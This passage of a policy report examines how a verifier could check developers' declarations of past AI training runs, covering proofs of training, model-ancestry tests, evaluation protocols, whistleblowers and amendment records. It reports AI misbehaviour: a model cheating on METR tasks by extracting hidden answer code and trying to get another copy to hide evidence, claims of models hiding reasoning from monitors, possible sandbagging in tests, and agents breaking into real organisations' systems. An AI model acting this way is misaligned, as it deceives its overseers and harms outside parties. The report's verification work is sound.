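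But the system depends on a monitoring program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. That is reasonable for their immediate purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, but it is a much bigger assumption to make about a state with skilled hackers. Secure hardware would help, although *OVIG* calls it an incomplete safeguard because AI work inside it can still be vulnerable to attack.

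The table applies these costs to the specimen run, which cost about $9 million. It assumes that the measured overheads would stay the same for a model with 70 billion weights, which none of these experiments tested.

| Method | Extra cost for a $9 million run | Largest model tested | Usable on a past run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating 260 of 1,000 segments | $2.4 million, for the verifier | Depends on the tolerance and hardware | Yes, with checkpoints and data order |
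| Memorization tests by Choi and colleagues | About $120,000, for the verifier | 1 billion weights | Partly |
| Live records by Liu and Sharma | Up to $1.7 million, for the developer | 2.02 billion weights | No |
| Exact repetition by Donaghy and colleagues | About $36 million, for the developer | 1.61 billion weights | No |

### Proof without showing the files

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove the result of a calculation without revealing its private inputs. In principle, a developer could prove every step of its training this way while keeping the data and weights secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each update and then combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run.

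These proofs are still far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image classifier. At that rate, proving as many steps as Gensyn's run contained would take more than two years, even for a classifier much simpler than a language model. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic about the method's future. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats it only as a fallback until it matures, which seems right.

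Liang and colleagues propose a proof that takes less computation and concerns only the finished model. The developer first commits to a checkpoint, much as it would by submitting a hash. The auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. Because the developer commits before seeing the text, it can't adjust the model to suit the test. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the training took.

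The prototype took 131 seconds to prove the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights, but this was a test of components, not a complete proof. Since the method needs only the final weights, it should also work on a model from years ago. It would confirm a model's score without exposing the model to theft, but it would not show what data or how much computing was used to train it.

### What remains testable for an old run

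Most runs in a first baseline will have had none of this preparation. The developer won't have derived the seed from the data, but the verifier can still repeat segments if the developer kept the data order and a few checkpoints. The memorization test can work too, as it did on the Pythia models, which were trained before the seed scheme existed. But the verifier loses the assurance that the developer settled on its account before the run. If the developer didn't keep the data order either, the verifier can't match particular data to particular segments, and both tests lose most of their value.

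Few developers keep every checkpoint. The specimen run saved 60 and kept 12, so if those 12 are evenly spaced, each gap covers about a twelfth of the run. Repeating the training in one gap would take roughly 377,000 chip-hours and cost $750,000. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat the chosen segment on its own chips and save checkpoints more often. The verifier then repeats only a few short stretches between the new checkpoints. This moves most of the cost to the developer, which is fair if its storage policy created the problem.

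The original chips may also be gone. Newer ones can repeat the work, but they may round differently, so the verifier will probably have to accept a larger error and will miss more small falsifications. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses part of this problem by reproducing the rounding behavior of AI chips on an ordinary processor. An ordinary processor would be far too slow to repeat a long segment of a large run, but it might be enough to settle a dispute about a few operations.

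If only the final model survives, the verifier can count its weights and test its knowledge. If it can describe events from November 2024, for example, it didn't finish training in June of that year. But the verifier can't confirm the total compute, because the model file doesn't show how many tokens the developer trained it on. A model with 70 billion weights would take 6.3e24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens and 1.26e25 FLOP on 30 trillion. To check the FLOP figure, the verifier has to rely on invoices, job logs and the other records used in compute accounting.

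### Which model came from which

If a baseline entry lists the wrong parent model, the compute totals for every later model are wrong. A model's weights contain good evidence of its ancestry, so a verifier can often check the declared parent without any training records.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models are related. Each layer of a model contains many units whose order is arbitrary. The random starting weights determine which unit ends up doing what, and later training usually leaves the units in their places. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. Units in the same position tend to match if the models are related, while the pairs look random if they are not. The test then calculates how likely unrelated models would be to match this well by position.

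The test found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairings of 21 openly available models built to the same design. One of the models had trained on another 750 billion tokens after splitting from its parent, more than a third of the amount used to train the parent. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2.

The first test fails if a developer reorders the units or changes the model's design, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one that lines up the units before comparing them. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it clearly separated related from unrelated pairs of models in their experiments. It also worked on models that Meta had made by cutting down a larger one, and could identify which layers of the original were kept.

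These tests would help in the case of the hidden 4e24-FLOP model described earlier, because they would find no relationship between the derived model and the public model that the owner claimed as its parent. The verifier wouldn't have the hidden parent but would know that the declared one was false.

Comparing a developer's models with each other can also point to an undeclared ancestor. If two models supposedly started from different random weights but test as related, they may share one. The verifier should first check whether the developer used the same seed for both, because two models with identical starting weights will test as related even if they have no training in common. The verifier also needs a strict threshold, because a hundred models make 4,950 pairs, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 50 of them even if none were related. The first test by Zhu and colleagues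 gave extremely small p-values for related pairs, so a much stricter threshold would still detect them.

The main gap in these tests is distillation. A student model has its own starting weights, so the tests classify it as independent of its teacher and can't reveal that a released model was distilled from an undeclared one.

Some tests need only a model's answers, so they can be used when a company offers online access but won't hand over the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares two models' answers to many random prompts and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated control models do. Higher agreement suggests that one model was derived from the other, though heavy later training can weaken the signal.

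*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead offers exact statistical tests of whether one model was derived from another. The tests need part of the parent model's training record, such as the order in which it saw Wikipedia articles. They also need either a lot of text from the other model or several new models trained for comparison. A rival state could use these tests to question a declaration before it had any right to inspect weights.

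### Matching released models to declared runs

With these tests, the verifier can do the completeness check described earlier, which matches every released model to a declared run. The verifier traces each model's ancestry back to either random starting weights or a model that someone else trained.

Suppose a developer declares 14 runs and has released nine models. The hashes of eight released files match checkpoints in the declaration. The ninth matches none of them, but a descent test shows that it is related to the model from run K-2025-014. If the verifier rules out a shared seed, the developer probably left out at least one post-training run. The developer may have a simple explanation, such as a merged or compressed version that nobody thought to list, but it now has to produce the records.

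This check is harder for models that customers can use only online, because the company can change the model behind a product name without announcing it. The verifier can send the same prompts to the service and the declared checkpoint and compare the answers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also describes proofs that a particular answer came from a committed model, but a company can supply them only for a model it can still run. For a version it withdrew last year, the verifier would need saved answers and the company's release records.

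Matching a model to a run doesn't prove that the run's description is true, so the verifier still has to test a sample by re-execution. Matching also can't reveal a model that the developer never released. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own engineers could match all nine of its released models to declared runs and still have an incomplete declaration. Shavit notes that transcripts companies might choose to publish have the same limitation, since they could prove how a company trained its known models but not that it had trained no others.

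## Establishing what past models could do

A verifier who has a complete and correct list of training runs still can't tell what the models can do. A training run took a specific number of operations, but a capability has no such single value. Testers measure it by giving the model tasks under a protocol that sets which tools the model may use, how the prompts are worded, how much time and computing power the model gets, and how its answers are scored. The same weights can give very different results under different protocols.

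### One model, several scores

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. In January, METR (2026) had tried to correct the common misreading that a time horizon is how long a model can work alone.

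Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

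The most useful figure depends on what the verifier is worried about. A model that breaks into the scoring system has shown a skill that matters for computer security, and the 11.3-hour figure leaves that skill out. But finding the answer in a hidden file doesn't show that the model could have done the long software project it was assigned, so the 270-hour figure is misleading too.

The estimates are so far apart partly because METR fits a curve to each model's results:

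chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. METR's test had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so an estimate of 71 or 270 hours comes from extending the curve past the longest task.

The curve also depends on the evaluator's calculations and choice of tasks. In March, METR (2026) described a calculation mistake that had made the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, so a developer that had declared 10 hours might have had to change the figure to 8, even though the model's answers were the same. The choice of tasks mattered even more for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes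 without the publicly available ones. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the difference mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

Better performance can even lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve fitted to the data became steeper. The task lengths are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had measured how long people took for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

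The third example, which involves no cheating or corrections, comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results for the same model, published on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter setup, which also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off.

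ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison mixed the two, setting Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard setup. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard setup, which is the figure comparable to Sol's.

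### Declaring the score with its protocol

A developer should therefore declare each score with the protocol that produced it, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. It should also keep the result of every attempt, because a verifier with only the final score couldn't recalculate it after a correction like METR's. This invented entry covers one test of the model from run K-2025-014, the example run used earlier.

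| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model tested | Final checkpoint of K-2025-014, identified by its hash |
| Test | Name and version; 400 programming tasks, none of them public |
| Tools and memory | Could run code; no internet; kept its earlier reasoning throughout each task |
| Prompts | Full text, with the number of versions the developer tried first |
| Limits | Highest reasoning setting; four hours and one attempt per task |
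| Safeguards | Off, so that refusals don't count as failures |
| Scoring | Cheating counts as failure |
| Result | 46%, with a margin of about 5 points; 52% if cheating counts as success |
| Best other result | 58%, with ten attempts per task |
| Records | Every answer, with the model's reasoning and its use of tools |

The developer has to declare its best other result because a developer that wanted its model to look weak could otherwise truthfully report its lowest. For example, ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both setups, and the twelve scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. All twelve runs together cost about $360,000, or about 4% of the $9 million cost of the specimen training run.

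A regulator could require every developer to use one standard protocol, so that it can compare their models. It could also require each developer to report the highest score that developer has obtained by any method. The highest score matters more for judging danger, since a thief or a careless employee wouldn't be limited to the standard protocol.

### Testing an old model again

Better tools can raise the score of a model that hasn't changed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public version of the benchmark's games. The original setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the system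 summarize long conversations instead, the score rose and the model produced only about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. A declaration that listed Sol at 13.3% would have been accurate at first but soon badly out of date, even though the model's hash still matched.

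These gains came from settings alone. Further training can also add capability, but it produces a new model with its own entry. How much a model gains depends on the training and the data, so the verifier can't use Sol's threefold improvement as a general correction for other models.

This is the main reason to preserve the models as well as their scores. Suppose a treaty forbids any model more capable than the best one on the start date, which the baseline lists as Astra, at 62.7%. Two years later, a developer's new model scores 90% with tools like those in the Provider Adapter setup. The verifier tests Astra with the same tools and it scores 99.9%, so the new model's score doesn't show a violation. Without a preserved copy of Astra, the verifier couldn't tell whether the increase from 62.7% to 90% came from a more capable model or from the tools.

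Along with the weights, the developer should keep a working copy of the software, the tools and the standing instructions it gave the model. Astra's higher score depended on OpenAI's software for preserving its hidden reasoning, and a verifier with only the weights might not be able to reproduce that score.

### Checking that it is the same model

A company can test one version of a model and release another. ARC Prize found that the released version of OpenAI's o3 did worse than the preview it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A baseline that listed only the released o3 would have understated what OpenAI's models could do.

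The safest check is to run the test on a computer that the developer doesn't control. The verifier picks a checkpoint from the declaration, loads it, confirms that its hash matches and repeats the test under the declared protocol. The score will rarely be identical, because model outputs are partly random. On the 400 tasks in the specimen entry, 44% would be close enough to the declared 46%, but 60% would need an explanation.

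Developers may refuse to let such valuable files leave their premises. METR tested Sol through OpenAI's online service, where OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, a name that suggests fewer safeguards. An outside tester can't see which weights produce the answers on such a service, but the verifier can compare the answers with the declared checkpoint's, as it would for a released model. An inspector would rerun a random selection of the prompts on that checkpoint at the developer's site, with the model's random word choices switched off in both the original test and the rerun. If the developer had used another model for 5% of the prompts, and every substitution was recognizable, checking 60 prompts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one substitution.

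The terms of access also matter. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review didn't change METR's conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A verifier would need the right to report its findings without the developer's approval, at least to the regulator or the other states in the treaty.

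### Models that do worse than they could

A low score may mean that the model is weak, that the test was poor, or that somebody wanted the score to be low. A developer can lower the score deliberately by choosing unhelpful settings or leaving the safeguards on. The model might also behave differently if it recognizes a test.

There is some evidence that models have the awareness they would need to hold back their ability in tests. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes claims by unnamed insiders that some unreleased models hid how they reached their answers, or gave explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. But none of these reports measures a model holding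 back its ability, and in METR's tests, Sol's cheating risked making its score too high.

An odd result doesn't prove manipulation. In the Standard setup, Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning effort set to "none" and 17.5% with it set to "low". A verifier might have suspected manipulation if a developer had submitted those two scores, but ARC Prize ran the tests itself.

The verifier can look for a pattern across several tests. It could compare the model with others trained with similar amounts of compute, read the model's reasoning during the tests, and ask staff what they use the model for. It could also train a copy briefly on similar tasks. If the score rises much more than brief training would normally raise it, the model probably had the ability already. These checks are more likely to catch a careless attempt to understate a model's abilities than a skilled one. METR says it could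 become more worried if future models showed much less bad behavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to rule this out.

### Abilities that outsiders can't sample

Anyone can test a released model, but outsiders know an unreleased one only through what its developer chooses to show them. Even METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one of the main public records of capability, covers public models and leaves out some of them.

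On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid OpenAI service. The release also included proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A correct proof is good evidence for a baseline because anyone can check it without access to the model, and it shows the model could do at least that much.

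It is much harder to tell from the manuscripts how often the model succeeds. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. The ratio, about 9%, isn't a success rate because a group can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it judged significant. OpenAI withheld the prompts and the model's name, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A verifier would want to know the model, prompts and compute behind such results, which an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

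Some of the results were also wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Even a proof that passes the computer's check may not prove what the paper claims. Researchers found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, didn't match the written proof. The lead researcher thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI has since claimed a result on another famous problem but kept the 1,147-page proof private, so outsiders can't yet use it as evidence.

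The Navier–Stokes work is the clearest evidence of a gap between internal and public models. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calls the model it used "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, and it had the proof by 5 September. About 10,000 copies worked at once, and staff passed useful ideas between groups, so a single copy might have achieved far less. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version partway through, so no single checkpoint produced the result.

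Employees also describe a gap between internal and released models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the employees said that the companies' next models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, and that some may never reach the public. This supports OpenAI's account that its internal models are ahead, but neither source gives scores from a common test, so the size of the gap is unknown.

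A developer may also decide not to release a model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at staying within its instructions and permissions, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A verifier that relied on public tests would have no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, even though a lack of ability had little to do with OpenAI's decision.

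The baseline therefore has to cover models in training as well as finished ones. If the verifier had tested public models to set a capability ceiling that took effect on 6 September 2026, the ceiling would have been below what OpenAI could already do. The developer should save a checkpoint of every large run in progress on the start date and let the verifier test it under the same protocols as the released models.

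## Finding omissions and handling revised declarations

Most of the tests described so far start from something the developer handed over, such as a model, a log or a list of chips. A developer that leaves a training run out of its declaration will normally leave it out of those materials too. To find the run, the verifier needs people who know about it or records kept by someone other than the developer.

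| Source | What it can reveal about a past run | Who would have to keep silent | Legal protection in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | That the run happened, what it was for and where the checkpoints are | Everyone who worked on it | Patchy in the United States, broader in the EU |
| Staff interviews | Runs and dates that people mention without knowing they are undeclared | Everyone interviewed, all telling the same story | Depends on the verifier's powers and the developer's confidentiality agreements |
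| Accounts and contracts | Rented chips, unknown subsidiaries, undeclared sites | Finance staff, the supplier and often an auditor | US securities law protects tips about fraud on investors, which a missing run may not be |
| Publications | Models and staff that the declaration omits | Nobody, once the text is public | Seldom needed |
| National intelligence | Messages, payments and files that the developer never meant to share | Anyone with access to them | Usually none, and the source may be committing a crime |

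### How many people know

Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in three developers' papers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, of whom 85 were "core" contributors. Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out others who could notice an undeclared run, such as data center technicians.

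The formula for checking a random sample of servers also applies to whistleblowers. If each person who knows about a run has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 94% for 287 people, 57% for 85 and 11% for 12. A dozen people might be enough for a short post-training run, so whistleblowers are much more likely to expose a hidden flagship model than a hidden modification of one. Nobody knows the real chance that a given person would report a run, and the formula probably overestimates the chance of exposure, because a developer with something to hide will choose the people least likely to talk.

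The best evidence about who reports wrongdoing is *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which covers cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But where the wrongdoing was ongoing and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years. A verifier that has to judge a baseline within months may therefore do so before a useful tip arrives. The sample comes from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how many people knew of wrongdoing and didn't report it.

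The number of potential witnesses may also be falling. Former employees said in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI is now tightening its security, which should make its models harder to steal but will leave fewer people able to notice an undeclared run. Automation has a similar effect, because a developer that uses AI systems as engineers needs fewer human engineers.

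### What a whistleblower risks

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. They don't protect someone who reports a danger that no law forbids. Leaving a run out of a declaration is illegal only if a law requires the declaration, so any law that creates a baseline should also protect people who report omissions from it.

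Late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections and weakened the safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who knows about an undeclared run. Connecticut's law also includes whistleblower protections (Tam, *United States*).

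The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would ban retaliation nationwide. The bill was still pending on 5 November after an attempt to fast-track it in September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal AI law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. Reporting a missing baseline entry would be protected only if federal law required the baseline or the hidden model was dangerous. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2026, but that Act doesn't require a full list of past runs either.

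Staff also have money and careers at stake. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In autumn 2026 it fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. OpenAI accused them of, among other things, sharing material with an outside AI-safety organization (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, 2026). Whoever is right, an employee considering approaching a verifier would want to know in advance that the company can't treat that as a leak.

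Rewards can offset some of this risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). The same share of SB 53's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo's shares were worth. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers who report a state, and to their families.

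### Interviews

Interviews can expose an omission even if no one decides to report it. The verifier might ask several engineers separately what they worked on in March 2025, which cluster they used and who restarted the job when it crashed. If three of them describe a run that isn't in the declaration, the developer has to explain it. Baker and colleagues would also let employees confidentially check the entries about their own work, so that someone who doesn't know of any violation can still notice that a run is missing.

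The developer must not be able to tell who said what. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer regularly send relevant staff to an office the verifier controls, where every visit lasts the same time. Scher suggests that, in an agreement between states, an interviewee's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the interviewee from a bullying inspector but might make it impossible for them to speak freely about a government project. Lie detectors are a poor solution because researchers haven't established that they are reliable for screening, although the CIA and NSA use them on all their staff.

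The verifier must also be free to use what employees tell it. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo can't publish information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms may be tolerable for voluntary research, but in a baseline check they would let the developer restrict the use of testimony against it.

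Scher also proposes that at least five employees in different divisions state in writing that no forbidden research is under way. For a baseline, cluster operators, training teams and the finance department could each sign the parts they know about, so that a false declaration would require several people to lie in writing.

### Accounts, publications and intelligence

Financial records are too coarse to reveal a single hidden run, but a lease on an undeclared building or regular payments to an unfamiliar cloud company should stand out. Developers can forge documents, though Baker and colleagues note that this is harder if the staff who would have to help can report it.

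Publications are the easiest source to access because the verifier needs nobody's permission to read them. Krawec describes an IAEA database that collects news, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries. She proposes a public version for AI. Useful details about past runs are often incidental. A research paper might compare four sizes of a model when the developer has declared only two, and the verifier can use its list of authors to identify people to interview. The verifier should archive these texts early, before companies edit or remove them.

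Intelligence agencies can look for runs without the developer's cooperation by intercepting messages, tracing payments for chips or recruiting someone inside. Scher expects this to be harder than finding weapons programs, because data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research that take up much physical space. An agency often can't reveal its evidence without exposing its source, and other states may suspect that it made the evidence up. The verifier can treat a tip from an agency as a lead and ask for ordinary records that would confirm it, such as the electricity bills for a named building.

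### Estimating the runs that nobody found

When two sources each reveal part of the history, their overlap gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals they can't all catch. Suppose records from cloud providers identify 8 large runs, former employees describe 6, and 4 runs appear in both sets. The employees remembered half of the providers' 8 runs. If they also remembered half of all the runs, their 6 imply a total of 12:

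estimated total = 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

The two sources found 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different runs, so both missed about 2. The verifier can then check whether the declaration lists those 10 and ask what other runs there were.

The estimate is fragile because the numbers are so small. A standard correction for small samples gives 11.6, with a 95% interval that reaches about 15. Matching errors matter even more. Employees may remember a run by its nickname while the provider lists it by job number. If the verifier misses one such match, the overlap falls to 3 and the estimate rises to 16.

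A more serious problem is that the method assumes that being in one source doesn't affect a run's chance of being in the other. A developer that wants to hide a run will keep it off the rented cluster and away from staff who might talk about it, so the same run is likely to be missing from both. Suppose there were actually 20 runs. Each source has an 80% chance of finding each of 10 ordinary runs, but only a 10% chance of finding each of 10 secret ones. On average, each source finds 9 runs and 6.5 appear in both, so the estimate is 9 × 9 ÷ 6.5, or about 12. The overlap looks reassuring because it consists almost entirely of runs that nobody tried to hide. If the secret runs had no chance of appearing in either source, the method would estimate only the number of ordinary runs.

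The nuclear record also omits any weapons programs that were never discovered, though Baker gives reasons to expect few of them. New leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid, and a weapon can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. The second reason is much weaker for AI, because a company can benefit from a secret model by using it for its own research.

A third source helps if it would miss runs for different reasons than the first two. Suppose an intelligence agency knows of 5 runs. If the first two sources had already found all 5, the estimate of 12 looks more credible. If they had found only 3 of the 5, they probably cover about 60% of all runs, which suggests a total of about 17. The developer's own declaration should never be one of the sources, because a developer that declares exactly what it expects the verifier to find will produce a perfect overlap and an estimate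 of no missing runs.

### Why a run was missing

Once the verifier has found an omission, it needs to know the cause, because a clerical mistake and a lie call for different responses.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The original logs give the right figure, and mistakes elsewhere go in both directions | Every mistake makes the developer's models look smaller |
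| Changed definition | Every entry of the same kind changes by the same rule | Only one entry changes, or the developer chose the new definition itself just before filing |
| Late discovery | The developer can name the files, say why it missed them and show when it found them | Staff discussed the run or opened its files before the filing |
| Deliberate omission | Someone renamed jobs, deleted files or told staff not to mention the run | Harmless runs are missing for the same reason |

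The direction of errors can be strong evidence of deliberate underreporting. If each error is equally likely to raise or lower a figure, the chance that ten independent errors all lower it is 1 in 1,024. But a single faulty script can cause all ten, so the verifier should check how the developer produced the figures before accusing anyone. Direction is also little help in judging whether a missing run was left out on purpose, since even an innocent omission lowers the total.

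A revision caused by a changed definition is usually easy to check. If the rules begin to count the arithmetic that chips repeat during training, the declared total for a run that did eight operations for every six previously counted will rise by a third, from 6.3e24 to 8.4e24 FLOP. Totals for other runs that used the same technique should rise by the same proportion.

Late discovery is the hardest explanation to judge, but it does happen. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic checked the records of 141,006 past runs of its own hacking tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. According to Anthropic, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic disclosed the three cases on 30 July.

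On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth cybersecurity incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The incident had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* explains that Anthropic had used an AI agent for the first search so it could disclose quickly, and that the search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, which it had brought in to investigate. Anthropic later widened its review from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

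The explanation is plausible because it specifies which records Anthropic missed, why it missed them, and what led it to find them. It also shows how a large search can create false confidence, since even a perfect review of the 141,006 transcripts would not have revealed an incident in a transcript outside that set. The approaching outside investigation probably helped, so the case is better evidence for bringing in a verifier than for relying on developers to keep looking alone.

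OpenAI handled another incident differently. Its agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, and the company chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI says there is no clear standard for reporting such behavior, according to Muncaster. That is a fair point, since the field has few legal duties to disclose, but without a standard, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer concealed an incident or had a different view of what counts. A baseline needs precise definitions partly so that developers can't use that excuse.

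These cases concern incidents during testing. Clear examples of developers correcting published accounts of how they trained a model are harder to find, perhaps because most accounts are too vague to need correcting. For example, a developer that says it trained on "public web pages" doesn't have to revise that statement when it discovers that its training data included another collection of web pages.

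### An amendment procedure

A verifier should expect corrections, since few developers will reconstruct several years of training without mistakes. The rules could give each developer 90 days after its first filing to correct the declaration without penalty. After that, the developer would have to report any error within, say, 14 days of discovering it.

Each amendment should create a new numbered version and leave the old text intact. Iraq replaced one "full, final and complete" disclosure with another, and a verifier can learn as much from how a story changed as from its latest form. The developer should submit a hash of every version and give a cause for every change. An invented developer's record might look like this:

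| Version | Filed | Change | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 March 2027 | First declaration, with 214 runs | – |
| 1.1 | 20 April 2027 | Chip-hours for 11 runs, some up by as much as 4% and others down by as much as 3% | Wrong time zone in exported logs |
| 1.2 | 14 May 2027 | Adds run K-2025-031, of 2e24 FLOP | The developer had searched only for jobs labeled as training |
| 2.0 | 2 September 2027 | New FLOP totals for all runs | The verifier changed the counting rule |

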